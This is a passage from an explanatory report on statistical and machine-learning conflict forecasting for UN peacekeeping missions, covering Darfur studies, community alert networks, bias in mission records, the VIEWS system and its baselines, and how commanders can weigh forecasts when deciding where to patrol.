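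log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = *a* + *b* × *N* + *c* × *K*

*p* is the probability of violence in a locality in a given month. *N* is 1 if a neighbouring locality had violence the month before and 0 otherwise. *K* is 1 if the locality has peacekeepers and 0 otherwise. The values of *a*, *b* and *c* are those that fit the records most closely. The left side is the logarithm of the odds, so if *b* were 0.7, violence in a neighbouring locality the month before would roughly double the odds of violence.

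Duursma and Read found that violence in one locality made violence in a neighbouring locality more likely the next month. Violence was less likely to spread if peacekeepers were present where it had occurred. But localities with peacekeepers were more likely to have violence than those without them.

A planner could use the finding about neighbours by watching the localities around this month's clashes. An experienced analyst might already expect fighting to spread, but the model estimates how much the risk rises. A forecast for a whole locality over a whole month is too coarse for choosing a patrol route.

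These patterns also come from a single set of records. To test a forecast, researchers could fit the model to the first 12 months and compare its estimates with what happened in the remaining six. Duursma and Read acknowledged that they would need a more complex model to account for the similarity between neighbouring localities. Without one, ten localities affected by the same military campaign can count as ten independent observations, which makes the results look more certain than they are.

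In their 2019 article, Duursma and Karlsrud combined JMAC data from Darfur with interviews in New York, Mali and Sudan. They argued that systematic analysis could help a mission's leaders decide where to send troops, guide work to prevent conflict and anticipate threats to the mission itself. The article makes a case that predictive peacekeeping is feasible and explores its practical and ethical problems. It should not be read as evidence that a forecast had passed a test in the field. In 2020, Duursma and Karlsrud still described data-driven warning tools as "now in reach", and the Darfur mission's mandate ended that December. (A later project at ETH Zurich, a Swiss university, also uses UN records.)

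### A model against a simulated warning system

In a policy brief from Harvard's Kennedy School, Lazicky (2017) set out to compare machine learning with the UN's existing way of anticipating attacks. She had three complaints about the existing system. Analysts usually judged risk from current violence, so they could miss places where other pressures were building. They had to condense many written reports in very little time. And the system covered only areas with UN staff or local liaisons, which left out people far from a base.

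Lazicky divided Congo, the Central African Republic and Somalia into 50-by-50-kilometre squares. A square counted as having conflict if at least one attack on civilians occurred there in 2016. She also graded severity by the number of conflict events and deaths. The model estimated both outcomes from conditions such as income, food security, employment, education, infant mortality, migration, the number of ethnic groups and conflict nearby. It also used terrain and distance to cities, borders and precious commodities.

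She tried logistic regression (another name for the logit model), the lasso and a random forest. The lasso is a form of regression that penalises large weights, so that factors which add little drop out. A random forest combines the predictions of many decision trees, each of which sorts the squares through a series of yes-or-no questions. The lasso was best at predicting whether a square would have an attack, and the lasso and logistic regression were best at predicting severity.

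Lazicky represented the existing UN system with a simulation that predicted conflict only from incidents of violence and a few measures of social cohesion. The machine-learning model was more accurate than this simulation in all three countries. The brief shows the scores only as bars on a chart, so it gives no exact margins.

It is also unclear what the scores measure. The chart's heading refers to accuracy "within conflict areas". If this means the share of violent squares that each model identified, the chart shows recall, and a model that marked every square as violent would score 100 percent. A mission would also need to know the precision, the share of squares marked as violent that actually were, to judge the result.

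The simulation is a poor stand-in for analysts and community alerts because it is based on past incidents and social cohesion. It lacks the current information analysts can get by reading that a ceasefire has collapsed or hearing from a chief that armed men have gathered outside a village. It is also less clear what the simulation represented in Somalia, where the UN's political mission had no infantry battalions of its own in the countryside. The troops there belonged to an African Union force.

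The comparison also used a yearly outcome, which suits a model better than a community network. Terrain and distance to a border are the same every week, so they can help identify dangerous places but not dangerous weeks. Local contacts are most useful for the coming hours and days, and a test on annual data doesn't measure this.

In other respects, the simulation may have overstated how well the existing system works. A computer can score every square in the country, including those where the mission had no contacts, and it doesn't overlook reports as a tired analyst might. The simulation might therefore have done better or worse than the real system. Lazicky's result is some evidence that social and geographic data improve on a record of past violence, but it does not show that machine learning is better than the UN's analysts.

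Researchers could test that claim with the analysts' past assessments. The mission in the Central African Republic had a Flashpoint Matrix, an expert assessment of places at risk, and the Congo mission had a similar framework. For each month, a model could choose as many places as the analysts had listed, using only data available when they made their list. The researchers would then count the later attacks in each set of places. The missions would have to release their old assessments, some of which would contain sensitive information.

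Lazicky proposed using a model alongside the community alert networks, not in place of them. The model would cover the whole country, and staff would use local contacts to corroborate its predictions or find out what was driving the violence. Analysts would enter data from aid groups into a dashboard and receive a rating for each area, such as low, moderate or high. Somebody would still have to set the threshold between "moderate" and "high".

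She also saw it as an advantage that analysts could enter numbers instead of reading a vast quantity of reports. But if they stopped reading the reports, the mission would lose part of the check she wanted to keep.

### What community alert networks can and cannot report

The alert networks came out of earlier failures to protect people. *Early Warning and Rapid Response Takes Root in UN Peacekeeping* (Levine-Spound, 2021), a policy brief for the Center for Civilians in Conflict, begins with a 2010 attack in Congo's Walikale territory. Over four days, about 200 fighters raped at least 300 women, 55 girls, 23 men and 9 boys within reach of a UN base. UN investigators found that the base did not yet have anyone to liaise with local people. They also cited poor roads, long distances and the lack of a usable telephone network.

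The Congo mission responded to massacres near its bases by introducing community liaison assistants, who manage the alert networks of local contacts. They also support local protection committees, which meet monthly, identify threats and draw up plans for their communities. The mission in the Central African Republic adopted the same approach, and Levine-Spound reports that the alert networks there are often its main source of information on imminent threats to civilians.

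The UN's procedures are designed for warnings about a specific threat, like the one from Ogossagou. Under a 2019 procedure, the mission in the Central African Republic defines an early warning as a serious and credible threat to civilians from armed groups, gangs or state authorities. Every early warning requires a rapid response.

A model's estimate fits badly into this procedure because it gives the probability of an attack without identifying a particular threat. If the model marked forty districts, the mission would have to mount forty rapid responses. It would make more sense to treat a high estimate as a reason to contact the network in that district. If local people confirmed a specific threat, staff could then issue an early warning under the normal rules.

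The networks' coverage also has gaps. Duursma and Karlsrud cite what other researchers call the bias of connectivity, meaning that people with phones are more likely to be young, urban and relatively wealthy. The Congo mission gave SIM cards to liaison assistants and local security committees, but the cards don't work where there is no signal. A network with few women may also receive less information about sexual violence, so Levine-Spound recommends that women make up a significant proportion of its members.

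A model that covered the whole country could help most in a place like Walikale in 2010, where local people had few ways to contact the base. It could rate an area as high-risk even if nobody there had called. The base would still have needed someone who could travel there and find out what was happening.

When a forecast and an alert agree, staff also need to check where each came from. Suppose a liaison assistant phones in an alert about threats in a town, and an officer enters it in SAGE, the missions' incident database. A model that uses SAGE data then raises its risk estimate for the town. The analyst may think two independent sources have confirmed the danger, when both depend on the same call.

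### Monthly warnings in the Central African Republic

In January 2023, the UN Global Service Centre (UNGSC), which provides logistics and technology to UN field missions, began a six-month project with students at ESADE, a university in Barcelona. According to UNGSC's *Student-led Innovation for Conflict Risk Mapping*, the students would use "real conflict-event mission data" and open sources to predict conflict. The centre's technology and analytics sections set the technical objectives.

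UNGSC's *Towards a Conflict Early-Warning System* describes the model the students built, which can forecast incidents within one sector of a mission or one battalion's area and in some cases estimates the number of deaths. The centre contrasts the model with existing UN applications, which only map incidents as they occur.

The sources it lists are mostly open data. They include ACLED, a database of political violence and protest, and AfroGrid and PRIO-GRID, which divide the map into small squares and give information on each. The students also used human development indicators and UN geographic data. The list contains no incident records from a mission, although the original plan was to use them, so the project provides little evidence of what SAGE data could contribute.

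The centre applied the model to the Central African Republic and reports that its monthly warnings "proved accurate". It gives no figures. To assess the claim, a mission would need to know:

- how many areas and months the test covered, and how many of them had violence
- how many warnings the model issued, and how many of these violence followed
- how many violent incidents occurred without a warning
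- how well the model did in areas that had recently been quiet
- whether the test months came after the data used to build the model
- how far the estimated number of deaths was from the actual number
- how well a simple rule would have done on the same data

The simple rule matters because conflict tends to continue in the same places. In a hypothetical country with 80 areas, 16 have violence each month, and 12 of this month's 16 also had violence last month. A clerk who used last month's list as this month's forecast would correctly predict violence in 12 areas, raise four false alarms and miss four outbreaks. Precision and recall would both be 75 percent, and the forecast would classify 72 of the 80 areas (90 percent) correctly.

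A warning system with those scores could fairly be called accurate, even though the clerk would have missed every outbreak in an area that had been quiet, and the mission would already know about violence in the other 12. The students' model may do much better than this, but nobody outside the project can tell without the figures.

The centre describes the model as "still in its infancy" and says it may have applications in the UN system. It does not report that the mission received the warnings or acted on them. Sarfati criticises the UN Department of Peace Operations for often introducing a technology before working out how it could help protect civilians. The student project could run into the same problem if it is developed further, since the launch notice does not mention mission commanders or analysts among those who set its objectives.

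### Why the records follow the peacekeepers

A model trained on a mission's records forecasts recorded violence, which may differ from actual violence. Suppose a northern district with a UN base has 10 attacks, and the mission records eight of them. A southern district with no base has 12, but the mission records only three. A model trained on these records would rate the north as nearly three times as dangerous, although the south had more attacks.

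Testing the model on the same database would not reveal the error. Next year's records would again show more violence in the north, so the forecast would appear correct. An analyst could find the error only by comparing the database with another source, such as news reports or interviews with people who had fled the south.

The finding that localities in Darfur with peacekeepers had more violence has at least three possible explanations. The mission may have put its bases in dangerous places. Peacekeepers may have recorded incidents that would have gone unnoticed elsewhere. Or their presence may have attracted violence, for instance because armed groups attacked their convoys. All three could be partly true, and the correlation alone does not distinguish between them.

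If bases are reliably associated with more violence, their locations can help predict where violence will occur, whatever the reason for the association. But a commander deciding whether to move a base needs to know whether it causes violence, prevents it or only leads to more of it being recorded. Someone who mistook the correlation for evidence that bases cause violence might conclude that withdrawing the mission would protect people.

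Researchers sometimes deal with this problem by finding a factor that affects where peacekeepers go but has no other connection with the outcome. They can then compare places that received peacekeepers for a reason unrelated to the violence. Duursma and Read considered this approach but thought such a factor would be very difficult to find within a single country. An airstrip, for example, might make the mission more likely to open a base, but it would also help reinforcements arrive quickly.

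Hultman (2021), writing for ZIF, a German centre for peace operations, calls the general problem selection bias. A mission that does its job "selects itself" into the hardest places, so its records come disproportionately from them. She also cites research that found peacekeepers respond to rebel violence against civilians, but found no similar pattern for violence by governments. If missions send fewer patrols where government soldiers attack civilians, they may have fewer records from those places. A model could then underestimate the danger from the host state's forces, which missions find the hardest to raise.

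### Ten villages with a warning

Successful protection distorts the records in a different way, because a deterred attack looks like a false alarm. Suppose a model warns that ten villages are at risk this week, and armed groups do intend to attack six of them. The mission has enough troops to patrol five villages. Three of the intended targets are among these five, and the patrols deter two of the three attacks. The figures are invented:

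| Villages | Warnings | Intended attacks | Recorded attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| With a patrol | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Without a patrol | 5 | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 10 | 6 | 4 |

Without any patrols, attacks would have followed six of the ten warnings, so precision would have been 60 percent. The mission used the warnings to deter two of those attacks, so the database shows a precision of 40 percent and the forecast looks worse than it was. If the mission had patrolled all ten villages and deterred every attack, precision would have been zero.

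The error gets worse when engineers retrain the model on the new records. Suppose the patrols keep going to the same five villages and the results stay the same. The records now show attacks in 20 percent of village-weeks in the patrolled villages, compared with 60 percent in the others. If the model has no data on patrols, it will link the difference to some other feature of the villages, such as their distance from the base, and its estimate for the patrolled villages will fall towards 20 percent.

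If the mission's threshold is 30 percent, the protected villages will eventually drop off the list of warnings. A planner may then send the patrols elsewhere, and the risk in those villages returns to 60 percent. The model's estimate will rise again only after enough attacks have killed or injured people in villages that the mission had been protecting.

The obvious remedy is to record the patrols and include them in the model. It could then estimate the risk of violence in each village with and without a patrol, say 20 percent with one and 60 percent without. Two estimates would be more useful to a commander than a single forecast, because the difference between them shows how much a patrol might reduce the risk.

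But the two estimates are reliable only if the villages with patrols were otherwise similar to those without, and good commanders would send patrols where they expected attacks. Suppose that in the same week a commander listens to the liaison assistants and sends the five patrols to five of the six intended targets. The patrols deter three attacks, so two of the patrolled villages are attacked. One of the other five villages is also attacked. The records now show an attack rate of 40 percent with a patrol and 20 percent without.

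The commander prevented more attacks than in the first example, yet patrols appear to double the risk. A similar process could explain the Darfur correlation. An analyst reviewing the model would need to know why the commander chose those villages, which an incident database would not normally include.

Like patrols, local mediation changes the records. Duursma (2021), in *Making disorder more manageable*, studied local mediation in Darfur between January 2008 and August 2009. He found that mediation after armed clashes significantly prolonged the lull in fighting in the area, even after accounting for whether a peacekeeping base was present. A model with data on bases but not mediation could therefore attribute a mediator's success to the wrong cause.

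Data on such responses are harder to get than data on violence. Lindqvist-McGowan, von der Maase and Timlick (2025), writing for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, call this a persistent gap for conflict forecasters. They welcome the UN's new Peace and Security Data Hub as an important step towards closing it.

### Comparing places with and without peacekeepers

Hultman proposes comparing places that have peacekeepers with similar places that do not. Researchers would need conflict data collected in the same way whether or not the UN is present. She suggests the Uppsala Conflict Data Program, which uses news articles, human rights reports and other written sources. In the ten-village example, independent reports would help researchers tell whether the villages without patrols were more dangerous or just had different records.

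Independent data still miss some attacks. Hultman acknowledges that under-reporting is always a potential problem, and journalists may find remote villages as hard to reach as peacekeepers do. If a UN base makes an area safe enough for journalists and human rights investigators to visit, the independent data may also be more complete near the base.

Finding similar places is harder than finding other data. Researchers can match two villages by population, distance from a road and past violence. They usually can't match them by what a liaison assistant told the commander, which may be why one village received a patrol and the other did not. The Darfur results suggest a further difficulty. If peacekeepers in one locality reduce violence in the next, a neighbouring locality without peacekeepers is a poor comparison, because it has benefited too.

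A mission could create a fair comparison by drawing lots to decide which villages to patrol. If ten villages seemed equally urgent and it had only five patrols, it could defensibly choose among them at random. Over many weeks, the difference in attacks between the patrolled and unpatrolled villages would show how many attacks the patrols had prevented. Commanders would probably dislike explaining the draw to the villages that lost, and they should not use one when they have good reason to think one village is in greater danger.

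Data on where peacekeepers are can also improve forecasts, though so far only modestly. In *Employing local peacekeeping data to forecast changes in violence*, Hultman, Leis and Nilsson (2022) used records of all UN peacekeeping deployments in Africa from 1994 to 2020. Adding these records to their models reduced the average error only slightly, but it made the models better at predicting whether violence would rise or fall, especially in countries that had hosted peacekeepers.

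Knowing the direction of change could help a mission decide whether to keep a base open, even if the size of the change is uncertain. The deployment data come from official UN maps, which show the locations and sizes of units but not which village a patrol visited on a particular night. Researchers can therefore use the data to help estimate the average effect of a base, but not the effect of a single patrol.

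### The danger to people who report

Better records would make forecasts more reliable, but they can also endanger the people who supply the information. Duursma and Karlsrud warn that someone could use mission data to identify informants or other vulnerable people. Removing names may not be enough to protect them. If a record shows that a female trader reported armed men at a particular market on a particular morning, and only two women trade there, armed men who saw the record could easily work out who spoke to the UN.

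A model does not need most of the details in peacekeepers' reports. The Darfur analysis used data by locality and month, and a table at that level could omit the source, the exact place and the hour. A mission could give such a table to outside researchers and keep the original reports under tighter control. The forecast would be less precise, because data that cover a whole locality to protect a trader cannot distinguish her market from the next one. Even a monthly total can be revealing if it contains only one incident.

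Missions also need to protect the database from intruders and misuse by their own staff. Duursma and Karlsrud note that the UN has already been a target of cyber-attacks, and that attackers could alter records as well as steal them. An armed group that deleted reports of its movements might lower the predicted risk for the next place it planned to attack. The researchers want missions to decide where to store the data, how long to keep them, and who in the field and in New York may see the raw reports.

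These limits conflict with the wish to share information across a mission. An analyst who can see only a monthly total cannot check whether it includes duplicate reports or rumours. But if every section and contingent can open the original reports, more people could expose their sources. One compromise would be to let a few trained analysts check the originals and give everyone else the forecast with a note on the quality of the evidence.

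The risk continues after the peacekeepers leave. Levine-Spound quotes a 2019 review of the Congo mission which recommended that state authorities ultimately manage the alert networks and early-warning systems entirely. He also notes that Congolese security forces regularly commit abuses against civilians. The army might then obtain a report that a villager had made to the UN about its soldiers at a roadblock.

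## Public forecasting systems and the cost of false alarms

Several research groups publish conflict forecasts that anyone can download, so a mission does not have to build its own model. The main example here is the Violence and Impacts Early-Warning System (VIEWS), which the Peace Research Institute Oslo (PRIO) runs with Uppsala University in Sweden. Public systems use data that do not depend on where peacekeepers patrol, although the news reports behind much of this data also miss remote places. Outsiders can compare the published forecasts with what happened later, which they could not do with the UN's student project in the Central African Republic.

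### What VIEWS forecasts

VIEWS divides Africa and the Middle East into square cells of half a degree of latitude by half a degree of longitude, or about 55 kilometres across near the equator. According to PRIO's *VIEWS*, the system publishes new forecasts every month. They estimate how many people will die in state-based conflict in each cell and each country for each of the next 36 months. They also give the probability that deaths will reach certain thresholds.

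State-based conflict means fighting in which at least one side is a government. The fighting in Juba in July 2016 counts because government troops fought Machar's forces, but a local militia's massacre of civilians, like the one villagers feared in Ogossagou, does not. The Uppsala Conflict Data Program, whose death counts VIEWS tries to predict, puts clashes between non-state groups and deliberate killings of civilians in separate categories. The original system, which Nygård, Olafsdottir and colleagues describe, forecast all three types of violence in Africa. A mission that used the state-based forecasts to protect civilians would be assuming that attacks on villagers occur where armies fight, and would need to check that assumption against local records.

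The inputs include past violence, socio-economic conditions, climate, geography and political institutions, according to PRIO (2025). Recent violence is one of the few inputs that can change sharply from one month to the next.

VIEWS uses only public data, so its forecast and a call from a liaison assistant are largely separate evidence, unless journalists have reported the same incident. But the forecast also lacks everything that villagers have told the mission in confidence.

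VIEWS combines the estimates of many smaller models. Its documentation lists each model's algorithm and group of inputs. Combining the estimates helps because errors partly cancel out when models make different mistakes. But an analyst who wants to know why an estimate has risen may have to trace the change through several models.

Cells on a border need particular care. In *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction Challenge*, Hegre, Vesco and colleagues (2024) explain that such a cell combines events from both countries. A mission could therefore see a high forecast for a cell in which all the fighting is across the border, where the mission has no right to patrol.

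### How accurate the forecasts are

In late 2025, PRIO published the VIEWS forecast for 2026 along with a summary of the system's record. VIEWS had correctly identified seven of the ten deadliest countries in 2024 and six of the ten in 2023. Ten countries picked at random from nearly 200 would include, on average, about 0.5 of the ten deadliest. PRIO does not compare VIEWS with a list of the previous year's ten deadliest countries, which might have done just as well because wars often last for years.

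PRIO acknowledges that the forecasts of deaths tend to be low. For Ukraine, VIEWS projected 28,300 deaths in 2026, less than half the 59,600 already recorded for 2025. One reason is that the figure is an average over possible futures, including some in which the war ends. If a war were equally likely to stop on 1 January or to kill 56,000 people, the average would be 28,000.

The VIEWS forecast for Sudan could easily be misunderstood. It projected 4,300 deaths in 2026, more than double the projection made a month earlier, and Håvard Hegre, who leads VIEWS, called it a "clear warning bell". But about 7,200 deaths had already been recorded in 2025, so someone who compared only those two numbers would expect the violence to ease. A commander would also need to see the previous forecast to recognize the warning.

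Country totals are of limited use to a mission deciding where to send troops within a country. *The geometry of conflict* (2026) gives an example from the border between Kenya and Somalia in the first half of 2023. VIEWS predicted more than seven deaths in each of 19 cells, but only seven cells had that many. At least 12 of the 19 cells, or about 36,000 square kilometres, were therefore false alarms, and precision was at most 37 percent. The forecast looked much like a blurred map of the previous year's deaths, with high estimates in the worst cells and medium ones around them.

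A rival model, ShapeFinder, predicted that eight cells would pass the same mark. ShapeFinder searches past records for sequences of deaths that resemble the current one and averages what happened next. The example comes from a paper that presents ShapeFinder, so it illustrates an error VIEWS can make but does not show how often VIEWS makes it. The counts also do not show how many of ShapeFinder's eight predictions were correct.

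ShapeFinder came out of PaCE, a research project at Trinity College Dublin. According to the college, Thomas Chadefaux, one of ShapeFinder's developers, leads a €150,000 successor called AICAP (Artificial Intelligence for Conflict Analysis and Prediction). AICAP is meant to outperform existing methods and offer interactive dashboards, according to its description on CORDIS, the European Union's database of research projects. ShapeFinder's visual patterns make it accessible to policymakers, according to its summary in the VIEWS challenge. These claims about accuracy and interpretability come from the developers, and the CORDIS description includes no test results. That description lists governments, charities, insurers, companies and news organisations as possible users, but not peace operations.

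### Baselines that assume violence will continue

A better test of a model is to compare its forecasts with those of a simple rule. VIEWS has organised two competitions that allow such comparisons. In the first, teams predicted changes in the number of deaths, and most of their models, including some very sophisticated ones, did worse than a rule that always predicted no change.

The second competition, the 2023/24 prediction challenge, attracted 24 contributions from 13 teams. The teams had to submit forecasts for July 2024 to June 2025 before those months began, using data up to April 2024 (Hegre, Vesco and colleagues, 2025, *The 2023/24 VIEWS Prediction challenge*). They also forecast each year from 2018 to 2023, using only data up to the previous October. The live forecasts are the stricter test because nobody could adjust a model after seeing the outcome.

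The organisers asked for a range of possible death counts with probabilities, because an average can hide a small risk of disaster. In their example, a forecast with a 99 percent chance of no deaths and a 1 percent chance of 120 averages 1.2 deaths, while a forecast with a 40 percent chance of no deaths and a 60 percent chance of one averages 0.6. Both averages look minor, but only the first forecast includes a risk of a massacre.

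The main score was the continuous ranked probability score:

CRPS = ∫ (*F*(*x*) − 1[*x* ≥ *y*])² d*x*

*F*(*x*) is the forecast probability of *x* deaths or fewer, and *y* is the number of people who die. The term in square brackets is 1 when *x* is at least *y* and 0 otherwise. A perfect forecast scores zero. If a forecast is a single number, its score is the distance between that number and the outcome.

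The organisers calculated the score for several baselines. The table shows the average scores for 2018 to 2023, and lower scores are better. Country scores are not comparable with cell scores because a country has far more deaths than a cell.

| Baseline | Countries | Cells |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody will die anywhere | 56.84 | 0.45 |
| The latest month's deaths will continue | 158.16 | 2.15 |
| Each month will resemble one of the past 12 in the same country or cell | 49.36 | 0.51 |
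| Each month will resemble one of the past 12 in the same cell or its neighbours | Not applicable | 0.45 |

At the country level, the best baseline used the past year's record. The baseline that carried forward the latest month did far worse, mainly because it scored 679 for 2023. Ethiopia probably explains that score. Very heavy fighting there in October 2022 stopped after a peace agreement the next month, but the baseline carried October's death toll through all of 2023.

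A forecast of no deaths anywhere would be useless to a mission, but for cells it matched the best of the other forecasts on this score, because about 99 percent of cells have no deaths in a given month. The baseline that included neighbouring cells did slightly better on the two secondary scores.

The main score also gives little credit for warning of a rare disaster. If 120 people die, the forecast that gave this outcome a 1 percent chance scores 117.6, almost the same as the 119.2 for the forecast that predicted at most one death. One of the secondary scores does separate them, because it depends on the probability each forecast gave to the range containing the actual number. A mission that chose a model by its main score alone could overlook a better source of warnings about massacres.

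A few extreme cases can also dominate a model's average error. In the year to July 2025, a single cell on the border between the Democratic Republic of the Congo and Rwanda had 8,814 deaths, according to *Dynamic Attention (DynAttn)* (2025), which uses past VIEWS forecasts as its benchmark. An error in that cell could outweigh good forecasts for thousands of others.

The 2025 article by Hegre and colleagues gives scores only for the baselines, so it does not show whether the teams' new models beat the simple rules. The organisers planned to evaluate the entries in a second article in autumn 2025. One entry drew its forecasts from each country's recent death counts, so it was close to a simple rule and could not predict a change in the trend.

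*Next-Generation Conflict Forecasting* (2025) presents HydraNet, a model that uses only the pattern of past violence in space and time. It outperformed the 2020 version of VIEWS for all three types of violence on average precision, a score that summarises precision at different levels of recall, even though VIEWS also used political and economic data. This suggests that those data added less than one might expect, though VIEWS has changed since 2020.

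### Comparing VIEWS with other public systems

The Conflict Alert System (CAST) comes from ACLED, the organisation behind the database of the same name. Hannes Mueller and Christopher Rauh, two economists, developed the model behind conflictforecast.org. The three systems forecast different things:

| System | Place | Period | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| VIEWS | Countries worldwide, and 55-kilometre cells in Africa and the Middle East | Each month, up to 36 months ahead | Deaths in state-based conflict |
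| CAST | Countries and their main administrative regions | Each month, up to six months ahead | Number of battles, explosions and attacks on civilians |
| conflictforecast.org (2021 model) | More than 190 countries | The next month, with longer periods also tested | A new outbreak of deadly violence |

CAST's target is the closest of the three to a protection mandate because it includes attacks on civilians. But its regions can be much larger than a VIEWS cell, and a count of attacks gives equal weight to an attack that kills one person and one that kills 50. The model behind conflictforecast.org is the most direct attempt to predict new violence, but this version makes forecasts for whole countries. None of the three is precise enough for a battalion commander to choose which village to visit on a given day.

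If VIEWS, ACLED, and Mueller and Rauh all forecast a rising risk, this is weaker evidence than three independent warnings, because VIEWS uses ACLED's data, and both VIEWS and Mueller and Rauh use the Uppsala data on deaths. Mueller and Rauh also contributed to *Forecasting fatalities* (2022), a technical report on the VIEWS model.

A mission in one country needs to know whether a tool works there. Baron, an analyst at The Hague Centre for Strategic Studies (HCSS), reviewed quantitative tools for Mali. He assessed machine learning, statistical inference and automated event databases on cost, access and how well they predicted violence. He argues that many traditional warning tools are too broad for conflicts within a country and that infrequent updates make them less useful. A mission could apply the same tests to any of the three public systems, and even a free forecast could be expensive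 if it has to hire someone to interpret it.

### Why new outbreaks are harder to predict

Forecasts are most valuable where they give a mission information it does not already have. *The Hard Problem of Prediction for Conflict Prevention* (Mueller and Rauh, 2021) describes the "hard problem" as predicting violence in a country with no recent history of it. Mueller and Rauh counted an outbreak whenever a country had a conflict death after a month without one, and found 2,112.

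Almost 90 percent of these outbreaks came within two years of earlier violence. The chance of a conflict restarting was close to 40 percent just after it stopped, but fell to about 0.5 percent after two years of peace and about 0.2 percent after ten. A model can therefore do well overall by identifying countries that have just stopped fighting, which most policymakers already know about.

Where the risk of violence is low, even a good model raises many false alarms. Suppose a model warns of 80 percent of outbreaks and raises a false alarm in 5 percent of peaceful cases. Out of 1,000 cases just after a conflict, 400 lead to renewed violence. The model correctly warns of 320 of them and raises 30 false alarms, so its precision, the share of warnings that are correct, is 91 percent. Out of 10,000 cases after more than ten years of peace, only 20 lead to violence. The model warns of 16 and raises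 499 false alarms, so its precision is 3 percent. The model distinguishes violent from peaceful cases equally well in both groups, so the difference in precision comes entirely from the base rate.

A precision of 3 percent is still about fifteen times the base rate. That could justify a telephone call or a visit by a mediator, but probably not redeploying a company.

Mueller and Rauh tried to improve conflict forecasts with more than four million newspaper articles. An algorithm sorted the words into topics, and a random forest combined the share of news on each topic with the country's conflict history. The upper branches of the decision trees relied mostly on conflict history. News topics mattered more in the lower branches, where the model distinguished between peaceful countries. Some useful topics were not about violence. For example, more news about trade or business was associated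 with a lower risk of conflict.

Mueller and Rauh report that this combination could forecast hard cases in tests that used only information that would have been available at the time. Their evidence is about countries, whereas a mission usually wants to know about districts. A quiet district in a country at war differs from a country that has been at peace for a decade, and the district may appear in the news only after an attack. Still, new outbreaks seem hard to predict at the local level too. Mueller and Rauh cite a detailed study of Colombia and Indonesia whose models predicted them poorly despite unusually rich data.

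They also argue that peacekeeping focuses on the easier cases. This is partly unavoidable because the Security Council usually sends a mission after a war has begun. But a mission can choose how much attention to give quiet districts within its area. Preventing a first attack may do more good than preventing a tenth if it stops a cycle of revenge from starting.

### Twenty warnings and ten patrols

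In an invented example, a mission watches 200 areas, and armed groups attack eight of them in a week. A model had flagged 20 areas for that week, including six of the eight, so 14 of its warnings were false alarms.

| | Attack | No attack | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 6 | 14 | 20 |
| Not flagged | 2 | 178 | 180 |
| Total | 8 | 192 | 200 |

Of the 20 flagged areas, 6 suffered an attack and 14 were false alarms, so precision is 30 percent. Six of the 8 attacked areas were flagged and 2 were missed, so recall is 75 percent. The base rate is 8/200, or 4 percent, so a flagged area is more than seven times as likely to suffer an attack as an average one. The risk in areas without a flag is 2/180, or about 1 percent.

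These figures describe a useful model, but seven in ten of its warnings would be false alarms. A company responsible for ten areas would get about one warning a week. If every week were like this one, the mission would have 728 false alarms in a year and would still miss 104 attacks.

Now suppose the mission has only ten patrols, and each can cover one area for the week. If commanders choose ten of the flagged areas at random, they will reach three of the attacked areas on average. Three other flagged areas and the two that the model missed will be attacked with no patrol present. If commanders choose from all 200 areas at random, they will reach only 0.4 attacked areas on average. The model is a great help if they know nothing else.

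But the commanders have other information, and the result depends on how they use it. With perfect knowledge, they could reach all six attacked areas on the list. If they chose very badly, all ten patrols could go to false alarms. Suppose analysts telephone contacts in all 20 areas and correctly rule out eight of the false alarms. Twelve areas remain, six of which will be attacked, and ten patrols will reach five of those six on average. If the analysts instead rule out six false alarms and two areas that are really in danger, the average is 3.3, only slightly better than choosing at random. The calls therefore help much more if the contacts are well informed.

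Local information could also help with the two areas that the model missed. A patrol sent to a random unflagged area would have about a 1 percent chance of reaching one of them. But if a trusted contact in an unflagged area reports armed men nearby, the commander has good reason to send a patrol there instead of to a flagged area. A rule that reserved all ten patrols for flagged areas would prevent the commander from doing so.

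The commanders also have to decide whether to split each patrol's time between two areas. Soldiers would then visit all 20 areas, but each area would have no patrol for half the week. This might work against attackers who avoid any place with regular visits, but it would work badly against those who watch the soldiers leave.

The commanders need a plan for the ten flagged areas that receive no patrol. They could warn local leaders, keep a helicopter ready or ask the host government's forces to go. If they do nothing, they should record why, since on average three of those areas will suffer an attack.

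The model also adds less if the mission already knew about the danger. If armed groups had attacked five of the six areas the week before, for example, the mission would learn of only one new area from the model, even though recall would still be 75 percent.

### When a patrol is worth sending

By the action rule in the first section, a patrol is worth sending when the probability of an attack times the harm it would avert exceeds its cost. The harm averted depends on how well patrols work, so a fuller version of the rule is:

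*p* × *e* × *L* > *C*

Here *p* is the probability of an attack, *L* is the harm an attack would cause, *e* is the share of that harm a patrol would prevent, and *C* is the cost.

Suppose *L* is 20 and *C* is 1, measured in the same unit. If a patrol prevents half the harm, it is worth sending when the probability is above 10 percent. If it prevents only a tenth, because the soldiers stay in their vehicles and leave before dark, the probability has to be above 50 percent. Mueller and Rauh, using their own framework for choosing interventions, also conclude that decision-makers should intervene less often and concentrate on the highest risks when interventions are less effective. Training soldiers to patrol on foot could therefore make a forecast more useful without changing the model.

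With too few patrols, passing this test is not enough. Commanders should choose the patrols for which the expected benefit exceeds the cost by the largest amount. In this invented comparison, the harm averted already takes account of how well a patrol would work in each place:

| Area | Probability of attack | Harm averted if an attack comes | Expected harm averted | Cost | Net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
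| Town with an army garrison | 50 percent | 4 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Market town near the base | 30 percent | 10 | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Remote camp for displaced people | 15 percent | 40 | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Hamlet with a strong local guard | 20 percent | 4 | 0.8 | 1 | −0.2 |

The displaced people's camp should get the first patrol, although it has the lowest probability of an attack and is the most expensive to reach. A commander who followed a map coloured by probability would send the patrol to the garrison town instead. Such a map omits the harm an attack would do and what soldiers could do about it, which is a common reason correct forecasts lead to poor decisions.

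The model's developers should supply the probability and say how reliable it is, but they should not set the other values. The head of mission is responsible for the mandate and should decide, with the leadership team, how to weigh deaths, displacement and sexual violence against each other. Civil affairs staff and community liaison assistants can explain what local people fear most. The force commander should estimate the danger to the troops and the effect of a patrol, with advice from the contingent commanders who would carry it out.

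Governments that contribute troops have a legitimate interest in the harm from false alarms because their soldiers bear much of it. But if each government privately set its own value for that harm, the same forecast would lead to a patrol in one sector and none in the next, for reasons nobody at headquarters could see. The mission should agree on the values with these governments before a crisis and write them down. The exact values matter less than the ranking of patrols they produce. If doubling the value for danger to troops changes only one of ten patrols, commanders can focus their discussion on that one.

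### Documented use by peace operations

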